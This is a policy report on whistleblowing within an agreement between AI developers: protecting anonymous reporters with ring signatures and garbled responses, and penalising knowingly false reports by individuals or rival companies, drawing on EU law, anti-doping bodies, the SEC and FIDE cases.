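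A could use the same trick to find out whether anyone has reported it, by having a manager deposit a false report about the company and wait to see whether it leads to anything. The escrow agent should therefore never tell depositors that a match has occurred, although A might still guess that one has when the triage body's questions arrive.

To make planting harder, a lawyer could confirm that each depositor is a different person who works or has worked at A. The agent could also require the reports to share a detail that an outsider wouldn't know, such as the name of the job. But strict matching would miss honest reports, since one engineer may know the job's name and another only the electricity bill. In the running case an ordinary inbox seems better, because one uncorroborated report can justify asking for records.

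Adding accusations together can cause problems even when no one plants any. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model offenders who can commit several offences and witnesses who fear retaliation. If a court convicts because the accusations together make it likely that the defendant committed at least one of the alleged offences, and the punishment is severe, witnesses' reports can become almost worthless as evidence. Offenders respond to this rule in a way that makes the other witnesses less likely to have seen an offence when one witness has, so that witness has less reason to expect support. The paper is preliminary theory and concerns separate offences, so it offers little guidance on several reports of one run. It does suggest caution about convicting A because one person alleges a skipped evaluation, another an uncleared run and a third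 a deleted log, when nobody can establish any of them.

### Proving membership without giving a name

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman proposed ring signatures in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001). A ring signature proves that one member of a group signed a message without revealing which member it was. The signer needs no help from the others, who may not know that she included them.

It relies on pairs of keys. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to turn one number into another, and a private key, which only its owner can use to reverse the calculation. A simplified version with three engineers shows the idea.

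1. The signer runs her message through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, say 20. Changing the message would change the fingerprint.
2. She picks a random number for each of her two colleagues and runs it through that colleague's public key. The results are 34 and 51, which add up to 85.
3. The three results must add up to a number ending in 20, so she needs 35 from her own key. She uses her private key to find the number that her public key turns into 35.
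4. She publishes the message, the three public keys and the three starting numbers.

Anyone can run the three numbers through the public keys, get 34, 51 and 35, and see that the total, 120, ends in 20. Someone must have used a private key to work backwards and make the total fit, but all three numbers look random, so a reader can't tell whose key it was. In the real scheme, the numbers are enormous, and a chain of encryptions replaces the sum because a simple sum would be easier to forge. The chain has to end at the value where it began, which is why the method is called a ring signature.

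If the triage body had a list of the public keys of A's 400 technical staff, the sender of Report 3 could prove that she was one of them. That would answer the hardest objection to anonymous reports, that B could impersonate an insider. Staff should create their own keys, because A could keep copies of any keys it issued and sign as its employees. The list also needs regular updating. If it still included people who had left, the engineer who wrote Report 2 could sign as an insider while working at B.

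B could still persuade or pay somebody at A to sign, and the signature would be valid. It shows that the signer belongs to the group, but not that she knows anything about the run or wrote the message herself. A ring of 400 people also gives her little protection if the message mentions a meeting that only four of them attended.

An ordinary ring signature would not reveal whether Report 3 came from three people or from one person signing three times. Joseph Liu, Victor Wei and Duncan Wong published a variant in 2004 that adds a tag, which is the same whenever the same key signs for the same group. Three different tags would mean three different keys. But if A got hold of the signed messages, it could identify the signers by ordering every engineer to sign a test sentence and looking for matching tags. To prevent this, the body would have to keep the signed messages away from A permanently.

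Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, keep signers anonymous but let a manager with a special key reveal who signed. Three people at different organisations could each hold part of the key and use it only after a finding that the signer had probably lied. The SEC's system works in roughly the same way, except that a lawyer keeps the record of an anonymous reporter's identity. Splitting the key prevents any one person from leaking the name, but a reporter who isn't a cryptographer may trust the lawyer more.

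### When the response gives the reporter away

Even a perfectly anonymous message can expose its author if A can see what the body does next. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), with someone who wants to catch wrongdoing, someone who may be doing wrong, and a potential whistleblower whom the wrongdoer can threaten. Their central result is that an authority that responds too readily to reports stops receiving them.

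Suppose one engineer at A knows about the uncleared run, and the triage body asks for A's records only when she reports it. A tells her that she will lose her job if a request arrives. A request would prove that she had reported the run, so she keeps quiet. No request comes, so the threat works without A having to carry it out.

Suppose the body asks for records in half of all months anyway, and in three-quarters of the months in which she has reported something. If A thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of her writing, a request raises its suspicion only to 27%. To keep its threat credible, A must also dismiss her whenever a request arrives, which happens in half of the months even when she has said nothing. If A loses 6 units by dismissing her, keeping the threat credible loses it 3 units a month on average. The threat lowers the chance of a request from 75% to 50%. If A loses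 10 units when a request arrives during a secret run, that reduction is worth 2.5 units, so the threat is no longer worthwhile.

If the body became more responsive and asked for records after 90% of reports, the engineer's silence would be worth 4 units to A. The threat would again be worthwhile, and the reports would stop. These invented figures show why the body has to ignore some reports and sometimes act when there is no report. The two economists call this garbling the information.

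Garbling burdens innocent companies, so it suits the early, less burdensome steps. Asking an innocent company for records every other month is tolerable, but sending inspectors that often would not be. The triage body could still use any reports to decide which records to read closely. Garbling also reduces what B could gain from a false report, since in this example a lie would raise the chance of a request by only 25 percentage points.

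Some experimental support comes from *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, in which Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose managers wanted to know how common harassment was. According to VoxDev, they surveyed 2,245 workers, asking some directly and giving others deniability. In the second group, a random share of answers were automatically recorded as complaints, so a complaint on file didn't prove that the worker had made one. The researchers knew the share, so they could correct for it afterwards.

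Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from a base of 1.5%, reports of sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%, and reports of threatening behaviour by 45% from 9.9%. Workers had evidently been holding back, especially about the most sensitive subjects. However, this technique measures how common a problem is among many people. It can't establish whether a particular supervisor harassed a particular worker, so the triage body could not use it to determine whether A started a run. The factory also had no competitor trying to get false complaints into the survey.

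### Anonymity and the declaration of interest

The body can't have both full anonymity and a declaration of interest that it can rely on. Honest answers would often identify the reporter, and anonymous answers are worth little because B's employee would write "none" in every box.

It can instead adjust the weight it gives the report. In the earlier illustration, a disinterested insider had a 1% chance of reporting a breach that hadn't happened, and someone linked to B had a 6% chance. If an unsigned message is equally likely to come from either, the chance of a false report is 3.5%. One such message then raises the probability of a breach from 5% to 31%, which is enough for a records request but just short of the 33% that would justify an inspection.

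A ring signature from A's staff list would make it less likely that B was behind the message, without revealing the sender's name to the body. If the chance that B was behind it fell from one in two to one in five, the probability of a breach would rise to 44%, above the threshold for an inspection.

But the signature can't remove the remaining one in five. The sender may work for A and also have a job offer from B. She can prove fairly easily that she works for A by showing that she holds a key on A's staff list. Proving that she has no connection with B is harder, because no list records every private conversation.

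A lawyer could narrow the gap for each sender of Report 3. The body would write to the three inboxes and offer each sender free advice from a lawyer on its panel. The lawyer would check the sender's identity and employment, take a full declaration of interest and keep the signed original, on the same terms as the SEC's. She would tell the body only something like "a current employee of A, with no declared connection to a competitor". If the same lawyer advised all three senders, she could also confirm that they were different people.

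The body could use its periodic questions to every member to help test the declarations. Each member would also give the panel a list of its employees, recent leavers and people it had offered jobs. The lawyer could check the sender's name against B's list. This would reveal a salary or formal offer from B, but not a verbal promise, cash, or a friend at B who suggested the wording. B might also leave its own agent off the list, although that would itself be a breach.

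A sender who trusts one lawyer with her name can show that she has no recorded tie to B while staying anonymous to both the triage body and A. She can't prove that she has no tie at all, but neither can a confidential reporter who gives the handler her name.

The three senders may not reply. Their silence isn't evidence that B wrote the messages, because an honest employee of A might have written once from a library computer and been too afraid to check for a reply. If none of them replies, the body would be wise to count all three as one message of unknown origin. Report 1 already gives it grounds to ask A for records, and the messages may still help it decide which records to read first.

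## Penalties for knowingly false reports

Suppose one of the three people who sent Report 3 answers the triage body's questions, and her answers reveal that she works at B and invented the run she described. Most people would want her punished. Now suppose the engineer who signed Report 2 turns out to be wrong about A. She has caused A the same trouble, but if the body punished her too, other engineers would stop reporting, including those who are right.

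### Which reports deserve a penalty

| Kind of report | Example from the running case | Is the claim about A true? | What did the reporter believe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly false | A member of B's staff writes that she works on A's cluster and watched the run start | Probably not | She knew that she had seen nothing |
| Reckless | B's lawyers write that A "has started" a run, on the strength of one overheard remark that they never checked | No | They did not know and did not try to find out |
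| Mistaken | The engineer hears of a very large job and takes permitted tests for a training run | No | She had good reason to think it was true |
| Unsubstantiated | A's records show a large block of computing, but nobody can establish its purpose | Unknown | It could be any of these |
| Malicious but true | The engineer reports a real uncleared run to hurt her old manager | Yes | She knew or believed that it was true |

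A rival rarely knows enough about A to be sure that an accusation is false. The member of B's staff in the table doesn't know whether A has started a run, but she knows she has never worked on A's cluster. Any lie that investigators can prove will therefore usually be about how the reporter got her information, and they can prove it without settling what A did. Even if A happened to start a run that week, she would still have lied about her source, and the body could act against her while it investigated A.

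Honest people sometimes embellish too. The engineer might write that she saw the job listing, when her former colleague described it over the phone, because she fears that nobody will act on hearsay. A strict rule would treat her as a liar. It would be fairer to penalise a false statement only if it influenced a step the body took against A, and to let reporters correct themselves without penalty until someone discovers the falsehood. Similarly, under WADA's anti-doping definitions, a person who attempts a violation commits none if she gives up the attempt before an outsider discovers it.

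The reasonable-grounds test exists to protect mistaken reporters, so punishing them would defeat its purpose. Punishing malicious but true reports would deprive the agreement of badly needed information.

Unsubstantiated reports are a poor target for penalties because "unsubstantiated" describes the evidence, not the reporter's honesty. If A had deleted its logs, a penalty for the engineer would reward A for deleting them. In its submission on reform of the EU Whistleblower Directive, NEIWA (2026), the network of European whistleblowing authorities, lists unattributed suggestions from its members. One stops short of a penalty but would deny protection to a poorly substantiated report even if the reporter believed it, and would let the office receiving the report judge how well it is substantiated. The engineer would then learn whether the law protected her only after reporting had exposed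 her to retaliation. An opposing suggestion is that the EU confirm that states may not add such conditions.

Reckless reports are harder to classify. They harm A as much as lies do, and if the rules punished only knowingly false reports, B could avoid penalties by not checking its claims. But a reckless individual is hard to distinguish from one who was frightened and in a hurry. The engineer also can't check her claim without asking colleagues at A for more information, which might expose them or tempt her to obtain files she should not have. B's lawyers don't face this problem, because she now works for B and they can ask her how she knows. A sensible regime would penalise individuals only for knowingly false reports, but hold companies responsible for reckless ones as well.

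### The European rules

Article 23(2) of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), requires member states to provide for "effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties" for reporters found to have knowingly reported false information, and for compensation of the resulting damage. Article 25 lets states treat reporters more favourably than the Directive requires, but they must still comply with Article 23(2).

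The Directive lets each country set its own penalties for knowingly false reports. WeMoral's *Penalties for false whistleblower report in EU* compares all 27 national laws and finds twelve with administrative fines, nine with criminal penalties and six that only withdraw protection. Spain's fines run from €30,001 to €300,000, while Latvia's run from €30 to €700. Ireland allows fines of up to €100,000 and prison terms of up to two years, and Greece requires at least two years in prison. WeMoral sells reporting software, and its table is not a legal authority.

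The table's no-penalty group is doubtful. WeMoral puts France, Hungary, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden in it, but Transparency International's *EU member states need to enhance their whistleblower protection laws*, which covers 20 countries including all six, reports that every law but one sets a penalty for knowingly false reports. Some laws may have changed since, or the two organisations may have counted penalties in other legislation differently. The entry for France is "no fine", for example, but the country's criminal code punishes knowingly false accusations to the authorities with up to five years in prison and a fine of €45,000.

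Transparency International also found that only 12 of the 20 laws penalise every form of whistleblower mistreatment that the Directive covers. In three countries, the penalties for a false report are much higher than some of the penalties for violating a whistleblower's protection. An employee comparing them may conclude that the authorities worry more about her honesty than about her employer's conduct.

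According to the European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024), roughly half of the member states failed to write the accused's right to compensation properly into their law. Several set penalties that the Commission thought too low to deter anyone.

### Anti-doping bodies and the SEC

UKAD can end its agreement with a whistleblower who knowingly lied and, where appropriate, charge her with tampering, an offence under the World Anti-Doping Code that normally brings a four-year ban from sport. However, the policy's section on false reports mentions only whistleblowers who have signed an agreement, even though the policy requires other informants to be honest too. A ban also means little to somebody who doesn't work in sport. Similarly, an AI agreement could discipline B's staff only if B had accepted its rules on their behalf or written them into their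 contracts.

The ITA asks more of reporters, who agree not to state anything they know or believe to be untrue, or should reasonably have known to be untrue. The engineer would break this promise if one more question to her former colleague would have corrected her. The ITA threatens sanctions only against people who "knowingly" give false information, so a careless reporter probably faces no punishment. But the engineer reads the broad promise before submitting her report, and she may not notice that the threat is narrower. An AI triage body could avoid this problem by using "knowingly" in both the promise and the threat.

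From January 2027, WADA's new standard will require anti-doping organisations to pursue athletes and their support staff who give investigators false or misleading information, if doing so amounts to a doping offence such as tampering. It also requires safeguards, including the right not to incriminate oneself and the right to a lawyer at one's own expense.

Whistleblowers who lie to the SEC risk prosecution even if they did not sign its declaration under penalty of perjury. A knowingly false statement to a US federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

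The SEC can bar claimants for fraudulent submissions, but its bars mostly concern frivolous award claims, which it defines as those with no reasonable or plausible connection to the enforcement action for which the person wants a reward. When it barred two people in September 2021, the SEC (2021) explained that each had filed hundreds of award applications unrelated to the cases in question. They had wasted the staff's time, but nobody had to decide whether they had lied about a company.

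### How often anyone pays

Reliable European figures on penalties for false reports do not exist. The European Commission's 2024 review examined only the text of national laws, because there was too little experience of how they worked. NEIWA complains that many states send the Commission incomplete data that cannot be compared, and the European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* calls for systematic data on procedures and outcomes. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) summarises recent Transparency International research on all penalties under the national laws, which range from €15 to €1 million. Authorities rarely impose them, and usually in small amounts. These penalties cover employers who retaliate as well as reporters who lie, so the number of reporters punished for lying must be smaller still. The Commission's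 evaluation is due by the end of 2026.

Carlton Fields reports one bar in the SEC's 2024 financial year, compared with five in 2025. The SEC received more than 50,000 tips over those two years.

A severe penalty may deter lying even if it is rarely imposed. Penalties may also be rare because lies are rare, or because liars seldom get caught. The figures aren't enough to tell which of these is true.

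### Accusations between chess players

FIDE, the international chess federation, makes it an offence to accuse another player of cheating if the accusation is "reckless or manifestly unfounded", so players can be penalised even if they did not lie.

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world chess champion, lost to 19-year-old Hans Niemann at a tournament in St Louis and withdrew the next day. Three weeks later he wrote that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had admitted. Niemann had admitted cheating in online games as a boy but denied ever cheating in person. He sued Carlsen and others for $100 million, and the parties settled in August 2023. Investigators for FIDE, the international chess federation, found no evidence that Niemann had cheated in person.

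In December 2023, FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission found Carlsen not guilty of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation, but fined him €10,000 for leaving the tournament without a valid reason. In this report's terms, his accusation was unsubstantiated. Niemann's earlier cheating gave Carlsen some basis for suspicion, but it was not evidence that Niemann cheated in St Louis.

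Carlsen had a strong personal interest in his accusation and made it publicly, yet the Commission did not find him in breach of a rule that covers recklessness. It could fine him for withdrawing because that did not require proving what he was thinking. An AI triage body could likewise penalise B for publicising an accusation while the body was examining it, or for a false answer on B's declaration of interest. Either would be much easier to prove than what B's managers believed about A.

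From late 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, another former world champion, repeatedly published statistics suggesting that various players cheated online. In November 2025 FIDE's management board filed a complaint against him with the same commission, covering about two years of his conduct, particularly towards the Czech grandmaster David Navara and the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, who had died the month before. FIDE described the matter as harassment and insults to personal dignity. Kramnik has denied wrongdoing.

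Someone who posts a hundred insinuations may never make one that is manifestly unfounded on its own, since each can pass for a request to look at some numbers. A federation that judges them one by one may do nothing while the harm accumulates. The triage body should therefore review each company's accusations together, perhaps once a year, and count how many came with evidence that staff could check.

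### What protection does to false reports

No experiment has tested penalties on companies that accuse competitors. The closest evidence is about protecting whistleblowers. In *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence* (2020), Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider had participants play employers, employees and prosecutors for money. An employer could break the law, an employee could report the employer, and a prosecutor chose whether to investigate. Employers also had a reason to dismiss unproductive employees, who could therefore gain by making up an accusation if the law protected them from dismissal.

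The researchers compared belief-based protection, which resembles the Directive's test, with fact-based protection. The first required an employee only to claim she believed the employer had broken the law, while the second required evidence. Belief-based protection produced more reports, both true and false. The false ones made prosecutors less inclined to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect on employers. These problems were smaller under fact-based protection.

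Despite the experiment's results, fact-based protection would probably do more harm than good in an agreement between AI developers, because it would discourage honest reports. The liars in the experiment wanted the protection itself, because it saved their jobs. B's employee has nothing to fear from A and lies to delay A's run, so losing protection if her claim failed would hardly affect her. But the engineer who once worked for A would risk a bad reference or a lawsuit if she could not prove what she reported.

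The effect on the prosecutors is more likely to apply to AI safety verification. If B's false reports led the triage body to ignore reports from rivals, A could break the agreement more safely. This is another reason to start with checks that take little effort.

In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (2021), Paolo Buccirossi, Giovanni Immordino and Giancarlo Spagnolo model rewards for whistleblowers together with sanctions for false reports and mistakes by courts. In their model, larger rewards call for tougher sanctions against liars. They think such programmes are not viable where courts often err or sanctions for lying are mild. Whether penalties harm honest people also depends on how accurate the investigators are.

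### Do penalties cost honest reporters nothing?

The usual argument for penalties is that they discourage liars and give everybody else no reason to change what they do, because only a person who knows she is lying can incur one, and an honest reporter knows she is not. WeMoral, for instance, concedes that a large fine may frighten honest people, but reassures them that the law punishes only knowingly false statements.

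This would be right if investigators never confused a mistake with a lie. In the earlier illustration, which uses invented figures, 5% of situations involved a breach, and a rival-linked reporter reported 30% of real breaches and wrongly reported a breach in 6% of the other cases. Out of 1,000 situations, this gives 15 true reports and 57 wrong ones. Suppose 19 of the wrong reports are lies and 38 are honest mistakes. If investigators identify 60% of the lies but also mistake 10% of the honest errors for lies, they penalise about 11 liars and 4 honest people, so about a quarter of those penalised would be innocent.

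With a stricter standard of proof, investigators might identify only 30% of the lies and wrongly condemn 1% of the honest reporters. They would then penalise about six liars, and fewer than one honest reporter for every ten liars. Half of the liars who would be penalised under the looser standard would escape. That seems worth accepting to protect the engineer from the penalty, because a body that has checked B's claim before acting on it has already prevented most of the harm.

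Honest people must also trust investigators to judge their reports correctly. Suppose the engineer sees a 30% chance that nobody will confirm her claim and, if nobody does, a 5% chance that the body will find that she lied. Her risk of a fine is then 1.5%. Her expected fine would be at most about €10 in Latvia, but between €450 and €4,500 in Spain. She gains nothing from reporting to offset this, and her real fear is of the worst case, which is a ruinous €300,000 fine in Spain or prison in Greece.

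A fine may not deter someone who lies for B. If she has a 10% chance of being found out, a €300,000 fine costs her €30,000 on average, which B could cover with a bonus. The penalty therefore deters a frightened person acting alone more than a liar whose employer compensates her.

The triage body can reduce the fear without giving up penalties. Someone not involved in the investigation should decide whether the reporter lied, and the body should have to prove that she did. Doubts about her claim should never count as proof. The NEIWA submission also suggests that officials tell people, before interviewing them, whether they are speaking as a witness, a possible suspect or a whistleblower suspected of lying, and explain their rights, including the right to a lawyer. At the triage body, a handler who began to suspect the engineer of lying would have to tell her so and stop asking routine follow-up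 questions. Otherwise an honest reporter would be wise not to answer any of them. The body could also publish its decisions on lying with the names removed, so that engineers could see what conduct had led to a penalty.

Finally, the office can penalize only people it can identify, and a liar who plans ahead will not give their name. Fines therefore fall mainly on careless liars and on honest people who trusted the office with their identity. Reporting through a lawyer reduces this problem only for people who agree to do it.

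Penalties on individuals are therefore less effective than the simple argument implies and can do much more harm. Modest penalties are still useful. A liar should lose her protection, any reward, and the right to ask for another, and the body could refer forged documents to the police. A fine large enough to deter B would be fair only if B paid it.

### Penalties for the company behind a report

The harm a false report can cause is another reason to hold B responsible. If a false report delays A by a month, A might lose tens of millions of dollars. The Directive promises compensation, but A could recover very little of that loss from an engineer on a salary. B can pay, and it also gained from the false report.

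Spain comes close to allowing this. It treats a knowingly false report as a very serious infraction, and Transparency International's *How well do EU countries protect whistleblowers* (2023) lists the fines for that class as €600,001 to €1 million for companies and up to €300,000 for individuals. A company that arranged a false report might fall under the higher range, though lawmakers were probably thinking of employers who retaliate. Even €1 million is far below the $10 million that would have made the confidential tip not worth the risk for B in the earlier example.

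One option is to make B reimburse A for the costs of the false report, such as staff time spent answering questions and the value of any delay. The penalty would then rise with the seriousness of the step that the report led to. But A has an interest in inflating its costs, and it would have to open its accounts to show what a delay was worth. A fixed schedule, with one sum for a records request and a much larger one for an inspection, would avoid a dispute over costs.

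The body could also suspend B's right to make formal accusations, as the test-ban treaty allows for abusive requests. In a two-member agreement, B is the party that watches A most closely, so the body should keep accepting information from B during the suspension, without any duty to act on it.

Publishing the finding that B knowingly made a false report about A costs the verification body nothing and clears A's name. It also warns regulators and customers, who will remember it if B makes another accusation. The body should wait until any appeal is over, and should name B but not its employee, whose career might never recover. If B is already well known for another reason, such as a recent lawsuit against A, publication might not change its reputation much.

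Other areas of law have had to decide when a company's accusation becomes an abuse. In the United States, a company is normally immune from competition law when it sues a rival. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Supreme Court held that it loses this immunity only if the lawsuit is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could expect to win. Judges consider whether the company was using the proceedings themselves to hurt its rival only after finding the lawsuit baseless. This order protects a company that sues out of spite but has a case. A triage body could assess B's letters in the same order, and so never penalise a malicious report that was true or well founded.

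WADA's rules offer a model for penalising companies that make false reports through others. Under these rules, tampering includes procuring false testimony from witnesses and falsifying documents submitted to an anti-doping organisation, and a "person" can be an organisation. An AI agreement could make it a breach for any member to procure a false report, whoever signs it.

### Proving the company's part

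The body would have to prove that someone acting for B asked for the report, drafted it or supplied its main facts, and that this person knew the report was false or did not care whether it was true.

- A draft that existed on B's computers before the employee sent the report, or a message in which a manager told her what to write.
- A payment, promotion or promise to cover legal costs that depended on her reporting.
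- An invented detail, such as a wrong name for A's cluster, that also appears in an earlier B document.
- B's own analysis of A. If its technical staff had told managers that the large job was probably a series of tests, and B's letter left that out, the letter was misleading at the very least.
- B's answer to the triage body's periodic question about its part in reports on A, if one of the items above contradicts it. The false answer is a breach whatever anyone believed about the run.

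The body can find most of this only if it can demand B's records as it does A's. The members would have to agree to that in advance. B's lawyers could reasonably object that their advice is confidential, but managers' drafts and records of staff bonuses are not legal advice.

Sometimes B sends a false report even though nobody there lied. The engineer tells her manager that she heard about a large job, the manager tells the lawyers that A is training a new model, and the lawyers write that there is "no doubt". Each makes the claim a little stronger without knowing that it is false. To prevent this, B should have to name a senior executive who certifies what the company did to check the claim before sending it. If B did nothing to check it, B can still report, but it has to say so. An executive who certifies checks that never took place has made a false statement that the body can prove.

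A broader rule would make B liable whenever an employee lied for its benefit, unless B had taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The United Kingdom has applied such a rule to fraud in large organisations since September 2025. The rule would save the body from having to find the manager who ordered the lie. But B's easiest precaution would be to require its lawyers to approve every outside report, which would stop employees from reporting B itself. The agreement would have to forbid that precaution, as the Directive does by penalising anyone who hinders reporting. For a small agreement, the narrower rule on procuring false reports looks safer.

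The employee who signed the report is usually the best witness to B's part in it. If she faces the full penalty whatever she says, she has good reason to claim that the idea was hers, especially if B is paying for her lawyer. The body could offer to drop her penalty if she explains who asked for the report and hands over the messages, much as cartel authorities reduce fines for the first company to confess. She might then blame an innocent manager to save herself, so her word alone should not be enough to penalize B, just as B's word alone was not enough to penalize A.
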